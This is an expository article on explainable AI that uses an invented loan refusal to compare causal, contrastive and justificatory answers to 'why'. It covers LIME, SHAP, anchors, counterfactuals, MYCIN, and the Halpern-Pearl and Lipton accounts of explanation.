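# Explaining and justifying machine decisions: what an answer to "why" must satisfy

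## Why-questions about machine decisions and the terms needed to answer them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) studies how to tell people why a computer system produced a particular output, such as why a bank's software turned down an application or why a diagnostic program ruled out an infection. The field began with medical advice programs in the 1970s and revived in the 2010s, when developers came to rely on models that even specialists find hard to understand. It draws on philosophy, psychology and law as well as computer science, because people who ask "why?" often want different things.

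An invented loan refusal makes the differences easy to see. A lender runs each application through a small model, a formula that turns facts about the applicant into points:

points = 2 × income (in units of €10,000) − 3 × missed payments

The lender approves anyone with 5 points or more. Ana earns €40,000 and has missed two payments, so she gets 2 × 4 − 3 × 2 = 2 points, and the lender refuses her. She asks why. The lender could give her

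- a cause: "Your income earned 8 points and your missed payments took away 6, which left you with 2, and we require 5."
- a contrast: "We refused you rather than approving you because you have missed two payments and not one."
- a justification: "We should not lend to people who probably cannot repay, and someone with your income and record probably cannot."

Ana might accept the cause and the contrast and still reject the justification. The arithmetic is correct, and with one missed payment she would have had 5 points. But the justification rests on a standard (lend only where repayment is likely) and a claim about the world (people with 2 points tend not to repay), and neither is in the formula.

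### What "why" asks for

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum and whatever explains it the explanans. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, adopts an older analysis on which a why-question is a yes-or-no question with "why" in front. "Why did the lender refuse Ana?" contains the question "Did the lender refuse Ana?" and presupposes that the answer is yes. That presupposed fact is the explanandum. The contrastive answer has a slightly different explanandum, which is that the lender refused Ana rather than approving her.

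"Why" is also ambiguous. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes two meanings, "how come?" and "what for?", with examples that Miller cites. Planets and ball bearings are both spherical, but we can explain the shape of planets only through physics and chemistry, since nobody made them round for a purpose. Ball bearings are round because their designers wanted them to roll.

Ana's lender can answer "how come?" by giving the arithmetic. "What for?" is a question about the people who chose the formula, who perhaps subtract 3 points per missed payment to keep losses down. That purpose is not in itself a justification, because purposes can be bad. If the designers had set the penalty to keep out the residents of one district, saying so would correctly answer "what for?" but would not justify the penalty. This is the difference between motivating reasons, the considerations on which someone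 acted, and normative reasons, the facts that count for or against the act.

Much of the technical literature uses "interpretable", "explained" and "justified" loosely. Miller, borrowing from the computer scientists Biran and Cotton, calls a model interpretable to the degree that an observer can understand the cause of its decisions. Explanation is one way to provide that understanding, and building a simpler model is another. A justification gives reasons why a decision is good, and it need not describe the process that led to it. Ana's model is about as interpretable as models get, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, hold that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. That seems right for an auditor but doubtful for Ana. She could use the formula to recompute her score, but she would still have to work out which part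 of it matters to her, and she would not learn whether a missed payment deserves so much weight.

Whether an answer explains anything depends partly on who hears it. A bank that tells an applicant "the algorithm outputted a 'no'" has perhaps given a reason for the refusal, but *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018) compares this to telling a child "Because I said so". In the paper's other example, a pupil in a physics lesson who asks why a car is red wants to hear about wavelengths, while a friend of the owner wants to hear about the owner's taste. On Besold and Uckelman's account, a reason counts as a practical explanation only if it is relevant to the purpose of the question, lets the hearer act in a more informed way, and is at least approximately true. Requiring only approximate truth is contestable because, although a physics teacher's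 simplification does little harm, a simplified account of a loan refusal might leave out the input that the applicant would want to challenge.

### Who asks, and what they do with the answer

Ana is the decision subject, the person whom the decision concerns. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, list three things an explanation might do for someone in her position: help her understand the decision, give her grounds to contest it, and tell her what to change to get a different result next time. These can come apart even in so small a case. If one of her two missed payments is a clerical error, she has 5 points and an excellent ground for contesting the refusal. If both are real, no amount of effort will undo them, and what she needs to know is that an income of €55,000 would have been enough. (The same paper denied that European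 data protection law gave her, as of 2017, any binding right to an explanation.)

An operator, who uses a system's output in their own work, wants to know whether to rely on it. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by the builders of an early medical program, notes that a physician who follows a program's advice remains morally and legally responsible for what happens to the patient. Developers, by contrast, want to find faults. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of unseen posts right. Their explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic, a fault that anyone who trusted the classifier for its accuracy alone would have missed. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples,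 and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

People who question a robot's or vehicle's behavior have often watched a whole course of action without taking part in it. Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, imagine a passenger whose self-driving car takes an unfamiliar turn, a player whose computer-controlled ally blocks the path, and a commander whose robot has dropped a high-priority goal for another. The passenger may only want to know where the car is going, but Langley and colleagues suggest that the commander may request a justification.

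A court has to determine whether a decision was lawful and, if not, who is liable. According to Wachter and colleagues, this is why legal scholars have cared about the internal logic of decisions, for instance to detect discrimination. Machine-learning researchers, they say, have mostly wanted to debug models or approximate them for other specialists. A court hearing Ana's case might well need to know how the formula treats other applicants, which no account of her own refusal could include.

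### Four ways to compute an explanation

When a model is too complicated to serve as its own explanation, developers use post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure produces after the decision. Four methods are common, and each can treat the model as a black box, feeding in inputs and recording the outputs.

LIME and SHAP both produce feature attributions, which are scores for how much each input contributed to an output. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, makes many altered copies of a case, runs them through the model, and fits a weighted sum to the results, with the copies most like the original counting most. In their example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The weights describe the model's behaviour for patients similar to this one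 and may be wrong for others.

Lundberg and Lee's SHAP divides the difference between a model's output and its average output among the inputs. Each input's share is the change in the expected output when one learns that input, averaged over every order in which one might learn the inputs. For a weighted sum with independent inputs, this share is the input's weight times its difference from its average. Suppose the average applicant earns €50,000 and has missed one payment, which gives 7 points. Then Ana's income contributes 2 × (4 − 5) = −2 and her missed payments contribute −3 × (2 − 1) = −3, which brings her score to 7 − 2 − 3 = 2. Her income added 8 points in the formula but counts against her here, because SHAP measures from the average applicant rather than from zero.

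An anchor is an if-then rule whose conditions almost guarantee the output, whatever the other inputs are. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) sets "almost" at 95%. For a model trained on data from a lending website, one of the paper's anchors is that if the applicant's FICO score (an American credit rating) is 649 or lower, the model predicts a bad loan. In Ana's case, "two missed payments, therefore refusal" would be an anchor only if at least 95% of the applicants sampled with that record earned less than €55,000.

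A counterfactual explanation states how the inputs would have had to differ for the output to differ. Wachter and colleagues give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. A decision usually has several such explanations. Ana's refusal has at least two, an income of €55,000 or one fewer missed payment, and which is the smaller change depends on how one weighs €15,000 more income against a missed payment. Wachter and colleagues prefer to offer a varied set of explanations and to consider which inputs the person can change.

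All four methods describe how outputs depend on inputs, and they would just as accurately explain a formula that deducted points for an applicant's surname. Their explanations can still serve as evidence in an argument about right and wrong. In the 2018 paper, one anchor for a model predicting whether released prisoners would be re-arrested included the conditions "male" and "black". Ribeiro and colleagues judged this rule by their own standard of fairness and concluded that the model would be unfair if anyone used it for bail decisions.

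### From MYCIN to Miller's survey

The first widely known program to answer why-questions was MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections. It reasoned with hand-written if-then rules. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* traces MYCIN's explanations to a debugging aid, a command Edward Shortliffe added to display the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team then had the rules translated into English so that physicians could read them. Randall Davis turned the command into WHY, which a user could repeat to move up through the program's goals, and added HOW to move back down.

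MYCIN could also answer questions about what it had not done. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe how the program found every rule that could have produced the missing conclusion and reported what had blocked each one. When a user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it found only one such rule, rule 33, and reported that the rule required a round organism, whereas this one was rod-shaped. When a user asked why it had not used rule 112, it answered that using the rule to identify the organism would have been circular, because the rule itself required the organism's identity, and it offered to display the circular reasoning.

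These answers came from a record of the consultation, so they had a faithfulness that LIME or SHAP can only approximate. MYCIN could cite a rule linking two laboratory findings to a particular bacterium, but it contained no information about why the conclusion followed from the findings. It also could not determine what a user wanted to know. The team found that some simple questions could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user already knew and what had come up earlier in the conversation. *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* describes a later prototype designed to fit the explanation to the user.

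Programs of this kind gave advice on one problem at a time. In 2017 Langley and colleagues called for "explainable agency" in systems that make and carry out plans over a long period. Such an agent should be able to explain the choices it made while planning, including the alternatives it passed over; report what it did, at different levels of detail; explain any departure from the plan; and put all this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people recognise. They knew of no system that could do all four. They also proposed testing whether someone who has heard the agent's answers can predict what it will do next, a measure that does not depend on whether people like the answers.

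Miller thought a more basic problem was that researchers in the field relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. He surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other, and drew four findings from them.

The point Miller stresses most is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they leave the alternative unspoken. Miller follows the philosopher Peter Lipton in calling what happened the fact and the alternative the foil, and Lipton's Difference Condition specifies what an answer has to cite. The right answer depends on the foil. Ana's missed payments answer her question if she had expected approval, but they don't explain why a formula made the decision if she had expected a loan officer to read her file.

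People also select which causes to include in an explanation. A complete causal account of the refusal would include Ana's decision to apply, the lender's choice of 5 as the threshold and the fact that the software was running that day, but people expect only one or two causes, and various biases affect which ones they pick. Miller's third finding is that probabilities "probably don't matter". This wording is stronger than his actual claim, which is that citing a statistic satisfies people less than citing a cause. He grants that likelihood bears on whether an explanation is true. If the lender tells Ana that most applicants with two missed payments default, she can still ask why they do, and what it has to do with her. Explanations are also social, in that the explainer fits them to what they think the other person already believes, which MYCIN could not do.

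Almost all of this evidence concerns people explaining things to other people. To apply it to machines, Miller relies on de Graaf and Malle's argument that people assign human-like traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect the same sort of explanation from them. This is plausible for a robot that talks, but less obviously so for a credit formula. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, also think that some why-questions have no foil. People typically ask these questions out of curiosity, and answering them requires the whole causal story behind a single fact. Ana's question probably does have a foil, which is the loan she expected when she applied.

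## Causal explanations: what made the decision come out as it did

The lender's arithmetic can show Ana how she ended up with 2 points, but it lists everything that went into the sum. Picking out what made the lender refuse her requires a definition of "cause" that applies to single events. Most scientific claims about causes are general, such as "smoking causes lung cancer". Ana is asking instead for an actual cause, which Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, illustrates with the claim that David's thirty years of smoking gave him cancer last year.

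### Structural causal models and actual causes

A structural causal model describes a situation with variables, and with equations that fix the value of one variable from the values of others. Ana's case needs four:

- income = 4 (in units of €10,000)
- missed payments = 2
- points = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments
- decision = refusal if points are below 5, otherwise approval

Circumstances outside the model determine her income and her missed payments. We can also use the equations to work out what the lender would have done if Ana had missed only one payment. We replace the second line with "missed payments = 1", leave the other lines alone and recompute, which gives 5 points and an approval. This kind of replacement is called an intervention. It can change only the values that depend on the one we replaced, so if we set her points to 5 instead, her income stays at €40,000.

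The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used models of this kind to define an actual cause. On their definition a fact, or a combination of facts, caused an outcome if

- the fact and the outcome both occurred (AC1);
- the outcome would not have occurred if the fact had been different, under certain permitted assumptions about the other variables (AC2); and
- no smaller part of the combination would do (AC3).

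AC3 excludes unnecessary parts from a cause. Without it, as Halpern points out, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then so did dropping the cigarette and sneezing. AC2 is the difficult condition, and the three versions of the definition, from 2001, 2005 and 2015, differ in the assumptions it permits.

The simplest policy is to permit none and leave everything else as it was. This is the "but for" test that lawyers use, which a fact passes if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Ana's missed payments pass, since one fewer would have got her the loan, and so does her income, since €55,000 would have been enough. Halpern proves that whatever passes the but-for test is a cause under all three versions, so both facts are causes, and the definition does not rank them. A lender that blames only the missed payments is therefore telling Ana the truth but omitting another cause.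 Which cause to mention depends on the contrast the questioner has in mind, an idea that *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) builds into the same framework.

### When either defect would have been enough

Suppose the lender adds a rule that any bankruptcy means refusal. Ben has the same income as Ana and, like her, missed two payments, but he has also been bankrupt. The lender would still have refused him without the bankruptcy, because he has 2 points, and it would still have refused him with 5 points, because of the bankruptcy. By the but-for test, neither the bankruptcy nor anything in his score caused the refusal, which can't be right because there was nothing else to cause it.

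The 2005 definition deals with this by letting us imagine other variables at values they did not have. If we imagine that Ben had enough points, his bankruptcy makes the difference between refusal and approval, so it is a cause. If we imagine that he had never been bankrupt, his missed payments and his income each make the difference, so they are causes too. As a safeguard, the refusal must still follow from the supposed cause when we undo any of the imagined changes. Halpern and Pearl added this safeguard because of an awkward case in which A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C kills the prisoner with his own gun. The 2001 version counted A's loading as a cause of the death, since it would have made the difference if B had shot and C had not.

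Under the 2015 definition, we may hold other variables fixed only at the values they actually had. Ben's bankruptcy is no longer a cause by itself, because with his points at 2 the lender refuses him either way. The combination of his bankruptcy and his two missed payments is a cause, since changing both would have got him the loan but changing only one would not. His bankruptcy and his income are another combination that counts as a cause. Halpern calls each member of a combination "part of a cause", and *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) follows his convention of calling the parts causes too. With that convention, the same three facts about Ben are causes under both the 2005 and 2015 definitions.

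Ben would still want to know the combinations. A plain list of causes doesn't show that Ana needed only one thing to be different, while Ben needed two. If the lender told Ben only that his bankruptcy was a cause, he might wait for it to drop off his record, apply again and get the same answer.

The 2015 version also avoids some odd results. In one of Halpern's examples, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a man's coffee, and a bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway. Under the 2005 version, the antidote is a cause of the man's survival, because it would have saved him if the coffee had been poisoned. Under the 2015 version, it is only part of a cause, together with the assassin's change of heart. Halpern admits that intuitions about this may differ. He thinks people can show that a definition of causation is useful, but not prove that it is the right one.

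Sometimes two defects would each have been enough for a refusal, but only one of them caused it. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Suppose the lender's software checks for bankruptcy before it computes any points, and stops if it finds one. Ben's bankruptcy is then like Suzy's throw. To represent this, we add a variable for the result of each check: "refused for bankruptcy" (yes) and "refused on points" (no, because the software stopped before computing them). If we hold "refused on points" at its actual value and take away the bankruptcy, Ben gets the loan. So the bankruptcy is a cause by itself, and his missed payments are not part of any cause.

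This is awkward for anyone who has to explain a black box, because software that stops at the bankruptcy and software that always runs both checks refuse exactly the same people. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) shows how to find actual causes of a classifier's output from its inputs and outputs alone. That is enough to establish which of Ben's facts would have had to change, but someone has to read the code or a log to learn which check led to his refusal.

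The same paper grades causes by responsibility. On the usual measure, a fact has responsibility 1 if changing it alone would have changed the outcome, and 1/2 if one other fact would also have had to change. Ana's income and missed payments each have responsibility 1. In the version with no stated order of checks, Ben's income, missed payments and bankruptcy each have responsibility 1/2.

### What the listener already knows

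Telling people a cause they already know explains nothing to them. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, therefore define an explanation relative to a listener, whose knowledge they represent as the set of situations that the listener considers possible. In the basic version, the listener knows the equations but not all the facts. A fact then explains an outcome if

- the outcome occurs in every situation the listener considers possible, so that there is no doubt that it happened (EX1);
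- the fact causes the outcome in every one of those situations in which it holds (EX2);
- the fact contains nothing superfluous (EX3); and
- the listener considers the fact possible but does not already know it (EX4).

Suppose Ana knows the formula and her income but not how many payments she missed. From the refusal she can work out that she missed at least two. "You missed two payments" is an explanation for her, but "you earn €40,000" is not, because she already knows it, even though it is also a cause. If she knew the formula and both facts, her refusal would have no explanation on this definition, because she would have nothing left to learn.

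Real applicants usually know their own income and record but not the formula. For such listeners, Halpern and Pearl offer a general version in which an explanation combines a fact with information about the causal model. In an example they borrow from Peter Gärdenfors, Mr Johansson has lung cancer after working for years in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows that asbestos causes cancer needs to hear about his job, while someone who knows about his job needs to hear that asbestos causes cancer. The formal conditions fit this example imperfectly, because they still require the cited fact to be new to the listener. For Ana, the new fact would have to be something like her score: she had 2 points, and the lender refuses anyone with fewer than 5. She would probably then ask why she had only 2.

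*Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) uses a later version of the definition, from 2016, which drops the requirement that the fact be news and adds that the cited facts must guarantee the outcome in every situation under consideration. Two missed payments guarantee a refusal if we consider only people with Ana's income. If we consider people on any income, the explanation must also cite Ana's income, because someone who earns €55,000 gets the loan with the same record. The length of a correct explanation therefore depends on the range of situations considered, which the definition leaves open. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025), which extends the definition of a cause beyond structural equations, also treats explanation as relative to what someone knows.

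Complicated models seldom allow such clean explanations, so Halpern and Pearl also define partial ones. If Victoria comes back tanned from the Canary Islands, her holiday explains the tan only if it was sunny there. Otherwise, she might have gone to a tanning salon. If the probability of sun was 0.9, the holiday is a partial explanation with a "goodness" of 0.9.

### Feature attributions as causal explanations

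The input with the largest SHAP or LIME score is not necessarily the main cause of a decision. For Ana's formula, if the inputs are independent, SHAP multiplies each weight by the difference between Ana's value and the average, so the scores depend on whose average one uses.

| Average applicant in the comparison group | Average points | Ana's income | Ana's missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50,000, no missed payments | 10 | −2 | −6 |
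| €80,000, one missed payment | 13 | −8 | −3 |
| €60,000, two missed payments | 6 | −4 | 0 |

The formula, the refusal and the facts about Ana are the same in every row. Her payment record counts three times as much as her income when she is compared with people who earn €50,000 and never miss a payment, but her income counts more when the comparison is with people who earn €80,000. In the last row, her missed payments contribute nothing because the average applicant has also missed two. But she would have got the loan if she had missed one fewer. A factor can therefore have a SHAP contribution of zero and still be a but-for cause of the decision.

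Merrick and Taly (2019) argue in *The Explanation Game* that results like these are informative if one knows what they mean. They read a SHAP value as explaining why this input got a different score from the inputs in a reference group, which people should choose to suit their question. This seems right, and it means that a SHAP value reported without its reference group is close to uninterpretable. It also means the lender can influence which factors the explanation emphasizes by choosing the group. If it would rather not discuss its penalty for missed payments, it can give Ana correct SHAP values that compare her with its richest customers.

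Inputs that are not independent cause a further problem. Merrick and Taly imagine a removal company whose system recommends every man and no women. In their data, all the good lifters are men. For a man who is a good lifter, SHAP as originally defined gives 0.05 each to his sex and his lifting ability, although the system ignores lifting, because learning that an applicant lifts well reveals that he is a man. A fairness auditor might conclude that sex accounted for only half of the recommendation. KernelSHAP, an approximation that draws the unknown inputs without regard to the known ones, gives 0.10 to sex and 0 to lifting, as one would expect. But to do this it has to evaluate the system on women who are good lifters, who do not appear in the data.

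Even with independent inputs, exact SHAP values can point to the wrong input. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two inputs, each 0 or 1:

| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |

When both inputs are 1, the output is 1, and only the first input matters because changing the second has no effect. Learning the first input raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1 if the second is unknown, but lowers it from 5/4 to 1 if the second is already known. These two changes cancel, so SHAP gives the first input a score of 0, while the irrelevant second input gets 1/4.

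Létoffé and colleagues respond to the possible objection that nobody uses models like this by giving examples whose inputs and outputs vary continuously, including some in which a small change in input can produce only a small change in output. These examples prove that the problem is possible but don't show how common it is.

A later paper, also called *The Explanation Game* (2025), goes further and shows how to get the SHAP scores one wants for a given case by choosing the model's outputs for other cases. A lender could do this to some extent without changing any decisions. If it gave extra points to people who would have got a loan anyway, the average score would rise and Ana's attributions would shift.

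Létoffé and colleagues propose a corrected version of SHAP that still averages over orders but averages a different quantity. A group of inputs has the value 1 if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise. An input's score is the share of orders in which adding it changes the group's value from 0 to 1. For Ana, only income and missed payments together guarantee a refusal, so each scores 1/2, regardless of what the average applicant is like. Ben's bankruptcy guarantees a refusal by itself, so adding it changes the value in four of the six orders, all except the two in which it comes last. It scores 2/3, and his income and missed payments score 1/6 each.

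This repairs the examples above, but nobody has found a fast way to compute the corrected scores exactly, and for complex models the method checks the guarantee only against a sample of cases. The corrected scores also give Ben's bankruptcy four times the weight of his missed payments, while the responsibility measure gives them equal weight. Both measures are precisely defined and based on what would have happened otherwise, so these properties alone do not determine how to divide the credit.

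### Models of a model

In practice, developers apply attribution methods to models with dozens or hundreds of inputs and approximate the scores. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) used the theory of actual causes to test LIME and SHAP on three sets of credit and income data. They checked whether changing a highly ranked feature alone could change the model's output, and whether holding that feature fixed stopped changes to the other features from altering the output. In the German credit data, which has 20 features, changing any one of the top three changed the output less than half the time, and often less than 30% of the time. Holding one of them fixed did almost nothing to stop the output from changing.

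The rankings carried some information, since features with higher scores were generally more likely to change the output. Failing to guarantee an output is also not necessarily an error, because neither of Ana's two facts guarantees her refusal. But the results count against reading "the most important feature" as "the feature that would have changed the decision". *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) reports the same kind of mismatch in data from a different field, the assessment of drilling prospects.

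The methods also give conflicting results. Mothilal and colleagues examined a hospital model that predicted patient admission from more than 200 features. LIME ranked the patients' main complaints highest and SHAP their demographic features, while a counterfactual-based method favoured triage information. An analyst's picture of the model could therefore depend heavily on which method they used.

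These results bear on a more general objection. Lundberg and Lee describe any explanation of a prediction as a model itself, a simpler one that approximates the original. If the simpler model always agreed with the original, there would be no need for the original. If it sometimes disagrees, then some of its explanations are about something other than the system that made the decision. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, find it ironic that researchers respond to a system nobody understands by adding a second complicated system. They illustrate what can go wrong with invented credit cases. One explanation cites "employment stability", which the model doesn't use. In another case, a developer runs approximate SHAP twice with different random seeds and gets two different sets of important features. (Whether language models describe their own reasoning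 accurately is a related question.)

The best reply is that simplified models can help people understand. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, notes that physics teachers begin with Newton, whose theory is false at high speeds, and that an account's accuracy is a separate question from whether it produces understanding. But physicists know roughly where Newton's theory fails and can warn their students, while someone who receives a LIME explanation usually gets no such warning. Ana's score is a weighted sum, so LIME could recover it almost perfectly. Ben's lender has a rule that overrides the sum, so a weighted sum that approximates both the score and the rule will be wrong somewhere. The reply therefore works best when the explainer can say how far the approximation holds.

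An accurate explanation can also be inadequate. In another example from Martens and colleagues, a lender tells a woman that she would have got the loan with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller request, but deliberately doesn't tell her that she would also have got it if she were a man. The explanation is true, but it omits the cause that would give her the strongest grounds for a challenge.

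### Causes of the output and causes of the model

So far the question has been why the model produced this output from these inputs. Martens and colleagues distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". The second question is about the world, and even specialists in causal inference tend to confuse it with the first.

Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, shows that a correct explanation of a model's prediction can be a poor guide to action. In his example, a bank grants a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000, and customers with savings of more than a million rent a safety deposit box. Everyone with a box therefore gets a loan, and a model trained on past customers might learn to predict loans from boxes. "You have a safety deposit box" would then correctly explain the model's prediction, but advising anyone to rent one would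 be absurd, because the bank decides on income and savings. Savings of 45,001 would be enough to secure the loan. Beckers concludes that attributions are suitable for explaining what a model does, but that guiding action requires a causal model of the part of the world it describes.

The same applies to Ana. The lender's formula treats her income and her missed payments as separate inputs, but her income may have caused her to miss the payments. If she would have made one of those payments on a salary of €45,000, that salary would have given her 9 − 3 = 6 points, and she would not have needed €55,000. Both figures are correct. The answer is €55,000 if her payment record is held fixed, and €45,000 if it can change with her income. Beckers proposes stating explicitly which variables an explanation assumes nobody will interfere with.

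One can also ask why the model is as it is. Yao adopts the philosopher James Woodward's view that one thing causes another if manipulating the first would change the second. On this view, a model's output has causes at several levels. A correct explanation of why a program classified an image as it did might cite features of the image or the distribution of labels in its training data. The two answers correspond to different places where one could intervene. Yao also argues that neither replaces the other, much as an account of the electrons in a processor does not replace an account of the program it is running.

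Suppose Ana's lender got its formula by fitting it to past loans. At least three decisions by its staff then helped to cause her refusal:

- **The data.** If the past loans came from a recession in which many people with missed payments defaulted, the penalty might be higher than data from better years would support. With a penalty of 1.5 points instead of 3, Ana would have had 8 − 3 = 5.
- **The target.** The developers had to decide what the formula should predict. Had they counted a loan as bad only if the borrower never repaid it, rather than whenever a payment was late, past lateness might have mattered less.
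- **The threshold.** Someone chose 5. With a threshold of 2, Ana would have got the loan with the same score.

LIME and SHAP leave out all of these because they take the model as given and vary only the inputs. They can also miss causes elsewhere in the software. Martens and colleagues point out that deployed systems usually surround a model with business rules and blacklists. If Ben's lender applies its bankruptcy rule outside the scoring model, an attribution for his score will list his income and missed payments but omit the bankruptcy.

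Structural causal models can include all of this, but only if the builder chooses to include it. Halpern and Pearl do not allow a model's background circumstances to serve as explanations, and they observe that turning such a circumstance into a named variable can create an explanation where there was none. The lender could build its model in either of two ways without writing a false equation. If it makes income and missed payments variables and the threshold a fixed part of an equation, every cause it can find will be a fact about Ana. If it makes the threshold a variable too, its own choice of threshold becomes a but-for cause of the refusal.

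If the lender gave Ana a complete and true account of what caused the refusal, including the formula, the log, the past loans and the reasons for the threshold, she could still ask whether it is fair to judge her by how other people with missed payments behaved. No further fact about causes would answer that. If one of her missed payments were a clerical error, the account would trace the refusal to that error, and almost anyone would conclude that the refusal was wrong. But that conclusion would also depend on the standard that lenders should decide on accurate records, which is not one of the causes.

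## Contrastive explanations: why this decision rather than another

Ana's income and her missed payments both caused her refusal, and the definition of an actual cause ranks neither above the other. But if she asks why the lender refused her and approved a neighbour who earns the same, citing her income would not answer her question. Since about 1980, philosophers have tried to work out which causes answer a question like this. They agree that it depends on the foil, the alternative the questioner has in mind, but disagree about what a cause must do to explain a fact against a foil.

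### From Willie Sutton to the Difference Condition

Alan Garfinkel's *Forms of Explanation* (1981) made the story of the bank robber Willie Sutton a standard example. A priest who was trying to reform Sutton in prison asked him why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied, "That's where the money is." The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places. His answer is true but useless to the priest, because it takes for granted that he was going to rob something. Garfinkel concluded that an explanation works only relative to a range of alternatives, which he called a contrast space.

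Bas van Fraassen had given such a range a formal role in *The Scientific Image* (1980). "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam rather than Eve ate it, why he ate the apple rather than a pear, or why he ate it rather than throwing it away. For van Fraassen, a why-question consists of a topic (Adam ate the apple), a contrast class (the topic and its alternatives) and a relevance relation, which determines what sort of thing counts as an answer. The question arises only if the topic is true and the other members of the class are false. If Ana asks why the lender refused her rather than her neighbour, and it refused them both, the lender should correct the question instead of answering it. But van Fraassen lets context determine the relevance relation, so his account doesn't tell the lender which causes of its decision to cite.

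Germund Hesslow's account is more specific. Suppose someone drops a lit cigarette on hay in a barn and the barn burns down. The cigarette and the oxygen in the air both caused the fire, but nobody would mention the oxygen. Hesslow argued that we are explaining a difference between this barn and others, or between this barn today and the same barn on other days. In outline, he required that the factor be a cause of the fire and that the barns that did not burn lack it. Every barn contains oxygen, so oxygen fails the second condition. If we compare the barn with one where someone dropped a lit cigarette on bare concrete, the cigarette fails too, and the hay explains the difference.

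David Lewis proposed that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we must cite a cause of the first that would not have been a cause of the second, had it happened. In 1979 Lewis visited Monash University in Australia rather than Oxford. Monash's invitation passes his test because it would not have caused a visit to Oxford. His wish to be among friends fails, since he had friends in both places and could have gone to Oxford for the same reason.

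Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, showed that Lewis's test accepts causes that don't explain the contrast. Suppose Oxford had also invited Lewis. Monash's invitation would still pass the test, because it would be a cause of his going to Monash and would not have caused a visit to Oxford. But it wouldn't explain why he chose Monash over Oxford. The test also fails when we ask why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis, a disease that only people with untreated syphilis get. If both men had syphilis, Smith's syphilis doesn't explain why he got paresis and Jones didn't, yet it passes the test because it would not have caused paresis in Jones.

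Under Lipton's own proposal, the Difference Condition, explaining why P rather than Q requires citing a cause of P and the absence of a corresponding event in the case where Q did not happen. Smith's syphilis therefore explains the contrast only if Jones had no syphilis. Lipton compares this to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an experimenter looks for the cause of an effect by comparing two cases that are alike except for the effect and its suspected cause. He also uses the condition to show why people explain the same famine differently. A drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, while a lack of food reserves explains why India had one when other countries with a drought did not.

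The weak point is the word "corresponding". Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but that absence is clearly the wrong one, and Lipton admits he has no principled way to exclude it. The condition also works badly when there is only one actual case. If a field deflects a particle that would otherwise have moved in a straight line, for example, there is no second particle to compare it with.

*Contrastive explanation and the many absences problem* (Lavelle and Botterill, 2013) amends the condition slightly to address the related puzzle of why only a few of the things that fail to happen explain anything. Ana's case raises this puzzle because she failed to make a payment, but she also failed to win the lottery. Comparing her with someone who made the payment and also didn't win the lottery picks out the missed payment as the relevant absence.

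### "Why me and not them?"

Suppose now that Ben has no bankruptcy on his record and has missed only one payment. He and three other applicants all get the loan:

| Applicant | Income | Missed payments | Points | Why the lender refused Ana and not this applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | €40,000 | 1 | 5 | She has missed one more payment. |
| Cara | €55,000 | 2 | 5 | She earns €15,000 less. |
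| Dev | €70,000 | 3 | 5 | She earns €30,000 less. |
| Emma | €60,000 | 1 | 9 | She earns €20,000 less and has missed one more payment. |

The causes of Ana's refusal are the same in every row. But her income cannot explain why Ben did better, because he earns the same, and her missed payments cannot explain why Cara did better, because Cara has missed as many. Lewis's test would wrongly accept Ana's income as an explanation in Ben's row, because her income was a cause of her refusal and could not have caused a refusal of Ben.

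Dev and Emma each differ from Ana in two ways. Lipton leaves open which differences an explanation should cite when there are several, whether they work in the same direction or against each other. This formula is simple enough that we can put the other applicant's values into Ana's application one at a time. Dev's income would give her 14 − 6 = 8 points and a loan, while his payment record would leave her with 8 − 9 = −1. So his income explains the contrast, and his payment record makes the contrast more surprising. Either of Emma's values would have been enough to get Ana the loan, so an explanation that mentioned only one of them would be incomplete. In a model where the effect of one input depends on the others, swapping values one at a time might give no clear answer.

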